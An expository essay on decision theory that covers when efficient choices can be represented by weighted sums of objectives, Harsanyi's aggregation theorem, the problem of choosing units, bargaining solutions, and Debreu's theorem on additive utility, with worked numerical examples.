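A choice that maximizes a weighted sum may not be Pareto-optimal if some of the weights are zero. Suppose a fifth employer offers a job that scores 9 for pay and 1 for free time. Job A, which scores (9, 2), dominates this job. But an agent with a weight of 1 on pay and 0 on free time ranks the two jobs equally, and may choose the worse one. When policies can be mixed, the policies that maximize a sum with non-negative weights are exactly those that no other policy beats on *every* objective. Economists call these policies weakly Pareto-optimal.

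Some Pareto-optimal policies do not maximize any weighted sum whose weights are all positive. Suppose an agent can reach every pair (x, y) in the quarter disc where x² + y² ≤ 1 and both x and y are at least 0. The pair (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal, because no other pair has as much x. From there, the agent could give up 0.005 of x for about 0.1 of y, which is 20 times as much. If it gave up only 0.00005 of x, it would get about 200 times as much y. The ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks, so if y has any positive weight, some small step away from (1, 0) increases the weighted sum. The pair (1, 0) therefore maximizes the sum only when the weight on y is zero. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a paper on combining people's utilities, notes that efficient points of this kind are not "proper" and do not maximize any sum with strictly positive weights.

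The problem arises only when the frontier is curved. Che and colleagues show that strictly positive weights always exist if the region has flat sides, as it does when the agent has finitely many basic policies and can mix them. For curved regions, they cite Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell's 1953 proof that every Pareto-optimal vector is at least the limit of vectors that maximize sums with strictly positive weights. For instance, as the agent's weight on y shrinks toward zero, its choice approaches (1, 0). With three or more objectives, though, some of these limits are dominated.

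Che and colleagues also found an exact test that works for any closed convex set. The first round takes a weighted sum with non-negative weights and keeps the vectors that maximize it. Each later round does the same to the remaining vectors with another weighted sum, and the final round uses only strictly positive weights. A vector is Pareto-optimal if and only if it remains after some series of such rounds, with at most as many rounds as there are objectives. For example, if the first round counts only pay, A and the fifth job both remain. The second round must count free time as well, and it eliminates the fifth job.

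### Wald's theorem about uncertainty

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved a theorem of the same form about uncertainty, now called the complete class theorem. Abram Demski explains it in *Complete Class* (2018). Each entry of the vector now describes how well a decision rule does in one possible state of the world, such as rain or sunshine, instead of on one objective. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. When there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can choose among rules at random, every admissible rule maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states.

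The separating hyperplane again supplies the weights, and dividing them by their total turns them into probabilities. The two sets of weights mean different things, since a probability expresses how likely the agent thinks a state is and a weight on an objective expresses how much the agent cares about it. Demski calls a similar parallel, between expected utility and sums of people's utilities, a "mathematical pun". (Putting people in place of states gives a result close to Harsanyi's theorem about social welfare.)

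Zero weights cause the same trouble here. Demski first claimed that every admissible rule is optimal under some set of probabilities that are all above zero, but a commenter gave a counterexample. Suppose a forecaster states a probability p that a coin will land heads, and loses (1 − p)² points if it does and p² points if it lands tails. Stating 0 is admissible, because nothing else does as well if the coin lands tails. But a forecaster who gives heads a positive probability q minimizes the expected loss by stating q, so only someone certain of tails would state 0. Demski corrected the essay, but suspected that the original claim might hold when there are finitely many actions. The result about flat-sided regions confirms this if there are also finitely many states and observations.

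### Options that the agent cannot mix

Suppose an agent must choose among options that score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two values, and cannot mix them. All three are Pareto-optimal, but (4, 4) never has the highest weighted sum when the weights c₁ and c₂ are nonnegative and not both zero. The three sums are 10c₁, 4(c₁ + c₂) and 10c₂. The average of the first and last is 5(c₁ + c₂), so at least one of them is higher than 4(c₁ + c₂).

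Tossing a coin between the two extreme options gives average scores of (5, 5), which dominate (4, 4). In a similar example from Demski, an action worth 2 in each of two possible worlds is admissible until the agent can mix actions worth (1, 10) and (10, 1). If the middle option scored (6, 6) instead of (4, 4), it would lie outside the line between the extremes, and equal weights would select it with or without the coin. So weights can fail to select an undominated option only if it lies in a dent in the frontier. Weighted sums therefore recover the whole frontier when it is convex, as Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, a study of how a machine can learn several objectives from a person's comparisons.

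Repeating a choice can have the same effect as tossing a coin. An agent that faces the same choice on two days can take (10, 0) on the first and (0, 10) on the second. Its total is then (10, 10), compared with (8, 8) if it takes the middle option, (4, 4), twice. An agent that makes many similar choices and cares about the totals therefore has more reason to use fixed weights than one that chooses once. Someone choosing once can take (4, 4) without wasting anything. She will do so if her VNM utility is the product of the two scores (16 for the middle option and 0 for the others), as it was for the agent who wanted balance among the four jobs. She would then refuse the coin toss too, so mixing helps only an agent that should judge efficiency by average scores.

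### Different weights for different options

Even when mixing is possible, the theorem guarantees only that weights exist for one policy chosen from one set of policies. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, based an objection on this in the comments on *A fungibility theorem*. He describes a decision procedure as taking a set of available options and returning one of them. A procedure might always return a Pareto-optimal option, but its choices from different sets might correspond to different weights, so that no single weighted sum reproduces them all.

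His examples are two rules for settling a bargain. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. An agent could use either rule to settle conflicts between its own objectives.

Suppose someone has ten free hours a week for music and learning Italian. In an ordinary week, an hour yields one point of progress in whichever she chooses. In some weeks a good teacher is in town, and an hour of Italian yields two points. If the starting point is no progress, both bargaining solutions give five hours to each subject, with or without the teacher. Her scores for music and Italian are (5, 5) in an ordinary week and (5, 10) in a week with the teacher.

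Each result is Pareto-optimal, but the first requires equal weights, and the second requires music to have twice the weight of Italian. With equal weights, she would spend all ten hours on Italian whenever the teacher was in town. With twice the weight on music, she would spend every ordinary week on music alone. (Fixed weights lead to such lopsided choices when each hour is worth as much as the last. Nisan thinks the theorem gives small donors a good reason not to divide their money among several charities, with some exceptions.)

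Nisan replied that she should judge her procedure before she knows which options she will have. A *prior* assigns a probability to each set of options she might face, which gives every procedure an expected score on each objective. If both kinds of week are equally likely, dividing the hours equally yields an average of 5 points of music and 7.5 of Italian. Playing music in ordinary weeks and studying Italian whenever the teacher is in town would average 5 points of music and 10 of Italian. Her procedure is therefore dominated, even though it makes an efficient choice every week. Any plan that is Pareto-optimal by this stricter test maximizes a single weighted sum.

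Wei Dai answered that applying the bargaining rule to whole plans instead of single weeks doesn't remove the difficulty, because the weights then depend on the prior. If the teacher is in town 10% of the time, the Nash solution selects a plan with average scores of (5.5, 5.5), which requires equal weights. If the teacher is in town 90% of the time, it selects a plan with average scores of (5, 10), which requires twice the weight on music. So the procedure still doesn't maximize any one weighted sum across all priors.

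I think both of them are right, but about different questions. Someone with one prior who can commit to a plan for life has no reason to reject Nisan's reply, because she makes only one choice and the theorem covers it. Wei Dai's answer matters for the more general question of whether efficiency requires her to carry the same weights from one situation to another. It does not, because the bargaining rule also never selects a dominated plan.

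### What the theorem gives an agent

The theorem establishes that an efficient policy has weights, but it doesn't supply them or require the agent to use them to decide. Wei Dai made the second point by comparing two ways to build a machine that acts on a Nash bargain. The designer could find the bargain, read the weights off the slope of the frontier at that point, and build a machine that finds the same bargain again by maximizing the weighted sum. Or the designer could build a machine that applies the Nash solution directly. With the first method, the designer must already have found the bargain to get the weights. The commenter who had defended the weights replied that the theorem shows only that an agent *can* always use them.

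Jesse Clifton and a co-author reach a similar conclusion about a wider group of arguments, including complete class theorems. These arguments show that an agent risks a dominated result unless it behaves as if it had some prior and some utility function. As with the VNM axioms, the agent doesn't have to calculate anything, and the arguments give no reason to choose one prior over another.

Nisan's essay also makes the stronger claim that an agent with a wasteful policy can find weights for which maximizing the weighted sum will get it more of some things it values and no less of any other. This can fail where the frontier is straight. An agent at (4, 4) that can mix (10, 0) and (0, 10) would do better at (5, 5), which maximizes the sum with equal weights. But (10, 0) maximizes the same sum, and an agent that moved there would lose everything it had on the second objective. To be sure of an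 improvement, the agent needs a further rule for choosing among the tied policies.

Weights are more useful for checking a choice that someone is about to make. One commenter on the essay imagined an agent with ten values and two options. The first option scores 100 on the first value and 0 on the other nine, while the second scores 99.99 on the first value and 50 on each of the others. Both are Pareto-optimal, but an agent that maximizes a weighted sum can choose the first option only if it gives the first value at least 5,000 times the combined weight of the other nine. Few people would accept that ratio once they saw it, and those who reject it should choose the second option.

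## Where the weights come from

An agent that thinks a weight of 5,000 is far too high still has to find a better one, and the hyperplane theorem doesn't provide a method. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi instead assumed that someone already ranks all lotteries consistently, and worked out how that ranking must relate to several narrower ones.

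### Harsanyi's theorem

In Harsanyi's paper, the narrower rankings belong to individual people, and the overall ranking is a judgment about what is best for society. Pitis (2023) points out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that the narrower rankings can equally represent one person's competing interests. Someone who cares about pay and free time can rank lotteries over jobs as if only pay mattered, as if only free time mattered, and all things considered. Each ranking that satisfies the VNM axioms has its own utility function.

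Harsanyi needed one more condition to connect them. *Pareto indifference* requires two lotteries to be equally good overall if they are equally good on every objective.

**Theorem.** If the ranking for each objective and the overall ranking satisfy the VNM axioms, and Pareto indifference holds, then there are numbers c, w₁, …, wₙ such that, for every lottery L,

U(L) = c + w₁u₁(L) + … + wₙuₙ(L),

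where U(L) is the overall expected utility of L and uᵢ(L) is its expected utility on objective i.

The reason is that expected utilities are averages, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant) is compatible with averaging at both levels.

1. Write down each lottery's expected utilities as a vector. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries with the same vector have the same overall utility. So overall utility is some function F of the vector.
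2. If the agent mixes two lotteries with vectors x and y, taking the first with probability t, the mixture has the vector t·x + (1 − t)·y.
3. Overall utility is an expected utility too, so the mixture's overall utility is the same average of the two overall utilities: F(t·x + (1 − t)·y) = t·F(x) + (1 − t)·F(y).
4. A function with this property can't curve. It rises or falls at a constant rate in each direction, which makes it a constant plus a weighted sum.

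Suppose three jobs have utilities of (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10) on the two objectives, and overall utilities of 0, 6 and 4. A fourth job has utilities of (4, 4). A lottery with a 20% chance of the first job and a 40% chance of each of the other two also has expected utilities of (4, 4), so it must be as good as the fourth job. The lottery's overall utility is 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 4, which is also the result of weighting the fourth job's utilities by 0.6 and 0.4. Once the agent has rated the first three jobs, the axioms fix the rating of the fourth, so the agent can't raise it to 5 just because it likes balance.

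Harsanyi's theorem is not in doubt, but *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) reports that his proof contains a mistake, which led later authors to publish various proofs. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* proves that the weighted sum still holds approximately when the theorem's assumptions nearly hold.

Nothing so far requires the weights to be positive. Pitis prefers this because one of the people whose preferences we combine might be a sociopath, and the overall ranking should perhaps go against that person's wishes when nobody else cares. Someone combining her own objectives will usually want positive weights, which follow from a stronger condition, *Strong Pareto*. It adds that a lottery is better overall than any lottery it dominates. If two lotteries differ only in free time, the one with more free time must then be better overall, so the weight on free time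 is positive.

The argument needs such a pair of lotteries for each objective. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, say that Harsanyi assumed this without stating it. If the pairs exist, the weights are unique for any given choice of utility functions; otherwise, several sets of weights can describe the same ranking. For example, if two objectives have identical utility functions, weights of 1 and 1 give the same total as weights of 3 and −1. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, add that under the stronger condition one can always choose weights that are all positive.

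The hyperplane theorem doesn't require an overall ranking, but the weights it gives for one set of policies may not fit the agent's choice from another. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the agent has an overall ranking that satisfies the VNM axioms, and its weights apply to every lottery. Such an agent gives music and Italian the same weights whether or not the teacher is in town. The bargaining rules that changed the weights from week to week don't contradict Harsanyi's theorem, because they violate the independence axiom.

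So an agent that already has such a ranking gets the weights from its own preferences, but an agent that is still forming its ranking needs another method.

### The problem of units

Moving the arbitrary zero of a VNM utility scale only changes the constant c, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. Changing the arbitrary unit, however, changes the weight needed to produce the same choices. If we score pay from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, every pay score becomes ten times as large, so the weight on pay must be divided by ten to leave the agent's choices unchanged. "Pay has twice the weight of free time" therefore means nothing until we fix both units. For the same reason, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay about an artificial intelligence that would act for everyone, chooses one particular utility function for each person before adding them up.

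A common solution is to scale each objective by its range, so that the worst available score becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, and then add the results with equal weights. Suppose an agent has options A, B and C, and then learns of a fourth, D.

| Option | Scores | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 2) | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 1 + 0.05 = **1.05** |
| B | (6, 8) | 0.6 + 1 = **1.6** | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 |
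| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 40) | | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Without D, the agent chooses B. With D, it chooses A. It never takes D, and the scores of A and B haven't changed, but D has stretched the range of the second objective from 8 to 40 and so made each point on it worth a fifth as much. Before D appeared, the agent would have given up 0.8 points of the second objective for a point of the first. Afterwards it would give up 4. (Learning of D might show the agent that 8 is a poor score. But if the scores are already utilities, they should have taken that into account.)

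Removing the worthless option C also changes the result. Without C and D, A is best on the first objective and worst on the second, and B is the reverse, so both total 1. With two objectives, range scaling ties any two options when neither dominates the other, so it cannot decide between them.

Dividing each objective by its standard deviation, so that all objectives have equal variance, still lets a new option change the choice between existing ones. In the example, adding D raises the exchange rate from about 0.83 to about 3.8 points of the second objective per point of the first, and the choice again switches from B to A. Another defect is that listing an option twice changes the variance, though it gives the agent nothing new.

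Karni and Weymark avoid the switch by using a fixed list of outcomes instead of whatever options are on offer. Each person's best outcome on the list has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. If someone is indifferent between X and a 70% chance of her best outcome (with the worst otherwise), X has utility 0.7 for her. If Y has utility 0.5 by the same test, the strength of her preference for X over Y is 0.2. They also add an axiom of impartiality to Harsanyi's conditions: if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent, the lotteries are equally good for society. Together, these conditions imply that all the weights are equal.

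They present this as a moral judgment that treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. Harsanyi also made a moral argument for equal weights, by asking what an impartial observer would choose with an equal chance of being each member of society. But such arguments rest on fairness between people, and an agent wrongs nobody by giving free time a lower weight than pay. The agent has no reason to treat the full range of each objective as equally important. If pay varies by £50 a month across the options and free time varies by 20 hours a week, equal weights would make the £50 matter as much as the 20 hours.

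The agent can instead judge the trade-offs directly. Suppose it decides that going from 0 to 10 on the first objective is exactly as good as going from 0 to 20 on the second. Then a point of the first objective has twice the weight of a point of the second, and A beats B by 22 to 20. If D becomes available, the agent takes it, because D scores 40, but A still beats B. The agent can use its preferences to find weights, and then use the weights to decide what to prefer, without circularity as long as it is surer of some comparisons than of others. For example, someone may know how much pay she would give up for Fridays off but have no idea how to rank twelve jobs that differ in six ways.

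### Weights from bargaining

Bargaining solves the problem of units in another way. The Nash solution ranks deals by the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal, so doubling one side's units doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* gives the example of two people who pool their money for a lottery ticket that might win them an exotic animal.

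| | First person's utility | Second person's utility |
|---|---|---|
| No ticket | 0.635 | 1 |
| Ticket b | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| Ticket c | 0.64 | 1.86 |

If they must buy one ticket or the other, maximizing the product of their gains selects b. The gains from b are 0.025 and 0.24, with a product of 0.006, and the gains from c are 0.005 and 0.86, with a product of 0.0043. Adding the utilities with equal weights would select c, by 2.50 to 1.90. The first person gets the preferred ticket because that person would lose so little by walking away. This advantage would disappear if a ticket offered a good chance of an animal the first person badly wanted.

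The method replaces an arbitrary unit with a disagreement point, and the weights then depend on that point. The commenter doubts that we would want moral weights to depend on how willing someone is to let everybody die rather than give way. Within one person, it is often unclear what the point should be. Someone weighing pay against free time has no other party who could refuse a deal, so they have to decide what would count as no deal, and different decisions lead to different weights.

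### Balance in prospects and balance in results

Many people want to do reasonably well on all their objectives together, and would dislike a life with plenty of one and none of the other. Whether a weighted sum can accommodate this preference depends on when the agent checks for balance. The earlier choice between (4, 4) for certain and a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) is an example.

| Rule | Coin toss | (4, 4) for certain |
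|---|---|---|
| Sum | **10** | 8 |
| Lower of the two averages | **5** | 4 |
| Average of the lower score | 0 | **4** |
| Product of the averages | **25** | 16 |
| Average of the product | 0 | **16** |

Two agents can disagree about the toss even if both say that they want the worse-off objective to do as well as possible. An agent that looks at average scores finds the toss well balanced, while one that looks at results sees that it will certainly end up with nothing on one objective.

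If the scores are utilities, neither kind of agent fits Harsanyi's theorem. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains why using a society where half the people have utility 20 and half have 0. Swapping the two halves should not change how good the society is. By the independence axiom, a coin toss between the two arrangements is exactly as good as either. Everyone's expected utility from the toss is 10, so everyone is indifferent between the toss and a society in which each person has 10 for certain. By Pareto indifference, the toss is exactly as good as the equal society, so the equal society is no better than the unequal one.

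Someone who thinks it is better has to give up one of these assumptions. An agent that averages over results, such as the one that used the product of pay and free time as its VNM utility, gives up Pareto indifference. The rules in the table that apply a minimum or a product to averages give up independence.

The agent may be able to maximize a plain sum and still prefer balance, because Harsanyi's sum is linear in utilities, not in hours or pounds. Suppose the scores measure quantities, and the utility of each quantity is its square root, so that the first few hours of free time matter more than later ones. Then (10, 0), (0, 10) and the coin toss between them each have a total utility of about 3.16, while (4, 4) has a total of 4, so the agent chooses (4, 4).

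The square roots work because each objective has diminishing returns. They don't capture the wish for pay and free time to be *equal*, because that wish concerns how the two relate. An agent with that wish can treat balance as a third objective, measured by the lower of the two scores. The coin toss then averages (5, 5, 0) and the certain option has (4, 4, 4). If pay and free time each have a weight of 1, the certain option wins when balance has a weight above 1/2. But the theorem has definite implications only for an agent that lists its objectives first.

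### Diamond's objection

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper, the economist Peter Diamond (1967) argued against the assumption that the overall ranking satisfies independence. Suppose that a doctor has one dose of a drug that Ann and Ben need equally, and that giving it to either would be equally good. Independence then implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

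Harsanyi replied in a 1975 paper that welfare economists are not exempt from the rules of rational choice. If anything, people who decide for others have more reason to follow them. Whether or not the doctor tosses a coin, one patient gets the drug and the other doesn't, and the toss makes neither result better for anyone.

A defender of expected utility can also count fairness as part of the outcomes. Losing a fair draw is different from losing because the doctor likes Ann, and the difference can have consequences. Soldiers may accept a draft by lottery and resent one that spares the sons of the rich. This reply is like counting regret in Allais's case, and it has the same weakness.

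Diamond's objection is weaker when applied to one agent with several objectives. Ben can complain that he never had a chance, but an objective such as free time cannot be treated unfairly. If an agent finds (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally good and does not value the coin toss itself, it has little reason to prefer a toss between them to either outcome.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of rational agents, takes the opposite view of independence in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of essays from 2022. He defends maximizing the product of expected utilities, or equivalently their geometric mean, when an agent acts for several parties or for several parts of itself. This method requires no common unit, and it never leaves one party with nothing if a better compromise exists. The product is 25 for the coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) and 0 for either result, which fits Diamond's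 view.

That agreement is where the product violates independence. Suppose the coin lands on (10, 0). The product is now 0 and another toss is worth 25, so the agent wants to toss again, as it will after every toss. If each toss costs a little, it can keep paying without ever accepting a result. It can escape by committing in advance or by remembering that the losing side has had its chance. Either way, its choice now depends on more than the outcomes still open to it. An agent that uses a weighted sum avoids this problem, but it finds it acceptable to give Ann the drug every time.

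### What the sum adds up

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that VNM utilities may not measure well-being. Mongin and Pivato give the example of someone who would rather take an even chance of $1,000 or nothing than $500 for certain. Her VNM utility must rise more between $500 and $1,000 than between nothing and $500. Her choice alone doesn't show that the second $500 does her more good than the first, because she may simply enjoy risk.

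For example, suppose two people's VNM utilities are the squares of their well-being. If each has a well-being of 5, the utilities add up to 50. If one has 8 and the other 1, they add up to 65. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum ranks the second outcome higher, although total well-being is 9 instead of 10.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks the objection is mostly about words. It assumes that well-being already had exact amounts, such as the 8 and the 1, which VNM utility fails to match. Before decision theory, she argues, "well-being" probably didn't refer to any one numerical scale. People could say which of two lives went better, but several scales were compatible with what they meant. Harsanyi proposed one of them and asked whether utilitarianism was true on that scale. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position.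 They argue that the critics have proved that VNM utility *might* not measure how strongly people prefer things, but not that it fails to, and that further axioms can ensure that it does.

The doubt matters less for an agent choosing among its own options. Someone may say that each extra hour of free time is worth as much to her as the last, and that she uses the square root only because she is cautious. She then ranks options by a weighted sum of the square roots, not of what she calls the real values. Her choices between lotteries are the same whether the square root reflects her caution or the value she places on free time. She needs to settle which it is only if the weights are meant to measure how much each objective matters apart from risk.

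### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's lotteries come with known probabilities that everyone accepts. His theorem breaks down if the parties have different beliefs. (It also causes trouble when objectives discount the future at different rates.)

Suppose Ann and Ben will divide £100 tomorrow, and each values their own share in proportion to its size. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 80%, and Ben thinks it is 20%. They could take £50 each, but both would prefer a bet in which Ann gets everything if it rains and Ben gets everything if it doesn't, because each would then expect £80.

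To recommend the bet, a mediator must favour Ann after rain and Ben after a dry day. Fixed weights can't produce this agreement, because a mediator who always gave Ann more weight would hand her the £100 in any weather, and one who always gave them equal weights would find every division equally good. If the weights start equal, a pound in the rain counts 0.8 in the total of their expectations if it goes to Ann and 0.2 if it goes to Ben, so rain leaves Ann with four times Ben's weight. In general, the mediator multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened. If Ann and Ben make the same forecasts the next day and it rains again, the ratio becomes sixteen to one. Nishant Desai, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell derived this rule in 2018 for machines that act for several people with different beliefs.

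Philippe Mongin had proved the underlying impossibility in 1995. Suppose two people and a social observer all satisfy Savage's axioms, so each has a utility function and their own probabilities, and the observer's ranking satisfies Strong Pareto. If the two people have different utility functions and agree about at least one pair of options, they must have the same probabilities. In the example, the observer has a single utility function for all weather, so its weights can't change with the weather. But respecting what Ann and Ben both want requires weights in a ratio of four to one in rain and one to four when it is dry. The two ratios would be equal only if Ann and Ben agreed about the chance of rain.

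The mediator may have reason to refuse the bet even though both people want it. The bet looks good to both only because at least one of them is wrong about the chance of rain. If the real chance is 50%, each will get £50 on average, the same as from splitting the money, but one of them will go home with nothing. Pitis objects to the shifting weights on similar grounds, since they lead to a worse result when the machine is better informed than the people it serves. A mediator that uses its own probabilities for everyone can keep its weights fixed, but it will sometimes refuse a deal that both parties want. If it accepts such deals, a person who keeps making bad forecasts will end up with almost no weight, however much is at stake for them.

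## Adding up value across areas of life

Harsanyi's weights apply to objectives that already have their own utility functions. Someone choosing how to live, or just where to live, first has to divide each option into parts, and the value of an option may not be the sum of the values of its parts.

### Pros and cons

In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone looking for a flat. Flat A is small and central and costs £800 a month. Flat B is larger, in the suburbs, and costs £600. The person lists the pros and cons and gives each a number.

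| | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|
| Location | +2 | −2 |
| Size | −1 | +3 |
| Cost | −3 | −1 |
| Total | −2 | **0** |

Flat B comes out ahead. If we add a row for the commute (+1 for A, −1 for B) and another for how late you can get up (also +1 and −1), the totals become 0 for A and −2 for B. Now A comes out ahead, though nothing about the flats has changed. We have counted the same advantage three times, because a short commute is part of what makes the location good, and getting up later is part of what makes a short commute good.

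An *attribute* is a feature of an option, such as size or location, that can take different levels. A utility function is *additive* over a list of attributes if it gives each level a number, its *subvalue*, and the utility of any combination is the sum of the subvalues:

U(size, location, cost) = V₁(size) + V₂(location) + V₃(cost)

The subvalues can absorb any weights, so the formula doesn't need separate ones.

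A subvalue measures what a level of one attribute contributes when the other attributes stay the same. If "good location" already includes the short commute, the commute contributes nothing more. A subvalue also differs from the value of learning that an option has that level. You might be dismayed to learn that you will be renting a flat of 200 square metres, because it is probably expensive or remote, but the size itself can still have a high subvalue. So location and cost can have separate rows even though central flats tend to cost more.

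Additivity reduces how many numbers an agent needs to represent its values. For ten yes-or-no features, it needs only ten numbers, one for each feature, if the absence of a feature counts as 0. Without additivity, it may need a separate number for each of the 1,024 possible combinations.

### Weak and strong separability

Whether an agent's values add up depends on its preferences. Preferences are *weakly separable* if the ranking of the levels of any one attribute never depends on the levels of the others. For example, you might prefer paying £400 for a flat to paying £500, whatever its size and location. Preferences are *strongly separable* if the ranking of combinations of levels within any group of attributes never depends on the levels of the remaining attributes.

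Schwarz shows the difference between weak and strong separability with two more pairs of flats. If both flats cost £500, you prefer 50 square metres in the centre to 40 at the beach. If both cost £400, you prefer the 40 at the beach. Your preferences over size and location together depend on the cost, so your preferences are not strongly separable. They may still be weakly separable, because weak separability only concerns flats that differ in one attribute, and the flats in each pair differ in two. For example, you may always prefer a larger flat, other things equal.

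A taste for equality can violate even weak separability. Suppose you care only about how much pleasure you and three friends have, and you want it to be equal. You prefer (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8), but (8, 8, 8, 8) to (8, 8, 8, 2), so whether you want the last friend to have 2 or 8 depends on what everyone else has.

### Debreu's theorem

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, proved the central result about additive utility.

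**Theorem.** Suppose at least three attributes matter to an agent, every combination of their levels is possible, and the agent's preferences over these combinations are complete, transitive and continuous. Then an additive utility function represents the preferences if and only if they are strongly separable.

(Continuity here means that small changes in the attributes never cause a jump in the ranking, and the levels themselves must vary continuously.)

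If utility is a sum, any attributes that two options share add the same amount to both totals, so they can't affect which total is higher. This property of preferences is called strong separability. It is much harder to show that strongly separable preferences can be represented by a sum, and the result depends on the attributes having enough levels. If each attribute has only a few levels, strong separability is not sufficient. Fishburn reports a proof by Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes that the finite case requires an unlimited series of ever longer consistency conditions. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* derives the classical results when only two or three attributes are finely adjustable, depending on which consistency condition the preferences satisfy.

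With only two attributes, strong separability adds nothing to weak separability, because each group contains just one attribute. An agent can then satisfy both conditions and still have no additive utility function. Here are one agent's utilities for nine jobs:

| | Little free time | Some free time | A lot of free time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pay | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Middling pay | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| High pay | 5 | 7 | 9 |

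The agent always prefers more pay and more free time. Starting from a job with low pay and little free time, it would rather move up to some free time than to middling pay (2 against 1). Starting from a job with middling pay and some free time, it would rather move up to a lot of free time than to high pay (8 against 7). If its values added up, each step in free time would be worth more than the matching step in pay, so the agent would prefer low pay with a lot of free time to high pay with little. But it prefers high pay with little free time (5 against 4), so its values don't add up.

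It violates *double cancellation*. Let (A₁, B₁) denote a combination of two attributes. If (A₁, B₁) is at least as good as (A₂, B₂), and (A₂, B₃) is at least as good as (A₃, B₁), then (A₁, B₃) must be at least as good as (A₃, B₂). With additive utility, this follows from adding the two inequalities, because the utilities of A₂ and B₁ appear on both sides and cancel.

Debreu's proof uses a geometrical result about families of parallel lines. On a graph of pay against free time, an *indifference curve* joins combinations that the agent finds equally good. The agent's preferences are additive if we can stretch and squeeze the two axes until all the indifference curves are parallel straight lines. A formula that multiplies attributes can also represent additive preferences. For example, the agent that ranked jobs by pay × free time has additive preferences as long as both scores are positive.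 Ranking jobs by the product is the same as ranking them by log(pay) + log(free time), so the agent's indifference curves are parallel straight lines on logarithmic axes.

When Debreu's conditions hold, the subvalues are unique apart from the choice of a zero for each attribute and a single unit for all of them. The agent can then say whether ten more square metres are worth more than a £100 cut in rent, and by what ratio, without considering lotteries. Schwarz suggests this as a reply to economists who think that only the order of utilities is meaningful.

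### Whether a better list would always add up

Schwarz suggests one way to understand separability. If someone has a basic desire for happiness, more happiness should be an improvement whenever everything else she cares about stays the same. So if her preferences over a list of attributes are not separable, the list must have left out or misdescribed some of her basic desires.

This diagnosis is sometimes right. Perhaps you prefer the beach flat at £400 because you could then afford the bus into town, while at £500 you would have to walk. The rent was then partly a stand-in for the journey, and the reversal may disappear if you list the journey and the money left over for other things as separate attributes.

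But the argument from basic desires supports only weak separability, and Debreu's theorem requires strong separability. Suppose someone's utility is career + family × health, with every score positive. More of each is always better, so each could be a basic desire. Option A gives her a career score of 3 and a family score of 1, while option B gives her a career score of 1 and a family score of 1.5. If her health is 1, she prefers A (4 against 2.5). If her health is 5, she prefers B (8.5 against 8). No sum of separate subvalues for career, family and health fits these preferences.

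We could replace family and health with "enjoyment of family life", scored as their product, and her utility would be a sum again. This is an improvement if she wants health only because it lets her enjoy her family. If she also wants health for its own sake, health needs its own subvalue too.

The taste for equality is harder to fit into a sum. We can add equality as a fifth attribute, as we earlier added balance to pay and free time, but the four friends' pleasures already determine how equal they are, so equality can't change while all four stay fixed. Debreu's theorem then no longer applies, and we can't use it to test whether a sum represents the preferences. Fishburn also notes that when some combinations are impossible, the subvalues may no longer be unique.

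In the extreme case, we could treat each whole flat as one level of a single attribute. Every ranking would then count as additive, and the claim that value is additive would be as empty as the claim that everyone maximizes something. Blaming the list of attributes when additivity fails is useful only if it leads to attributes that the agent recognizes as its own concerns and that can vary independently.

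### Adding up under risk

An agent may have additive preferences between outcomes that are certain without having an additive VNM utility function. Suppose it can choose between two coin tosses that affect its health and its job.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | good health, good job | poor health, bad job |
| Second toss | good health, bad job | poor health, good job |

The two tosses each give a 50% chance of good health and a 50% chance of a good job, and differ only in how they combine health outcomes with job outcomes. *Additive independence* requires the agent to be indifferent between any two lotteries that, like these, have the same probabilities for each attribute taken separately.

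In the 1965 paper *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, Fishburn defined independence through indifference between gambles of this type and proved that it makes VNM utility additive. The proof for two attributes is short. Choose baseline levels x₀ and y₀ and set U(x₀, y₀) = 0. Indifference between a toss of (x, y) and (x₀, y₀) and a toss of (x, y₀) and (x₀, y) means that

U(x, y) + 0 = U(x, y₀) + U(x₀, y).

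The first term on the right depends only on x and the second only on y, so utility is a sum. This holds even with only two attributes, without requiring double cancellation as an extra condition.

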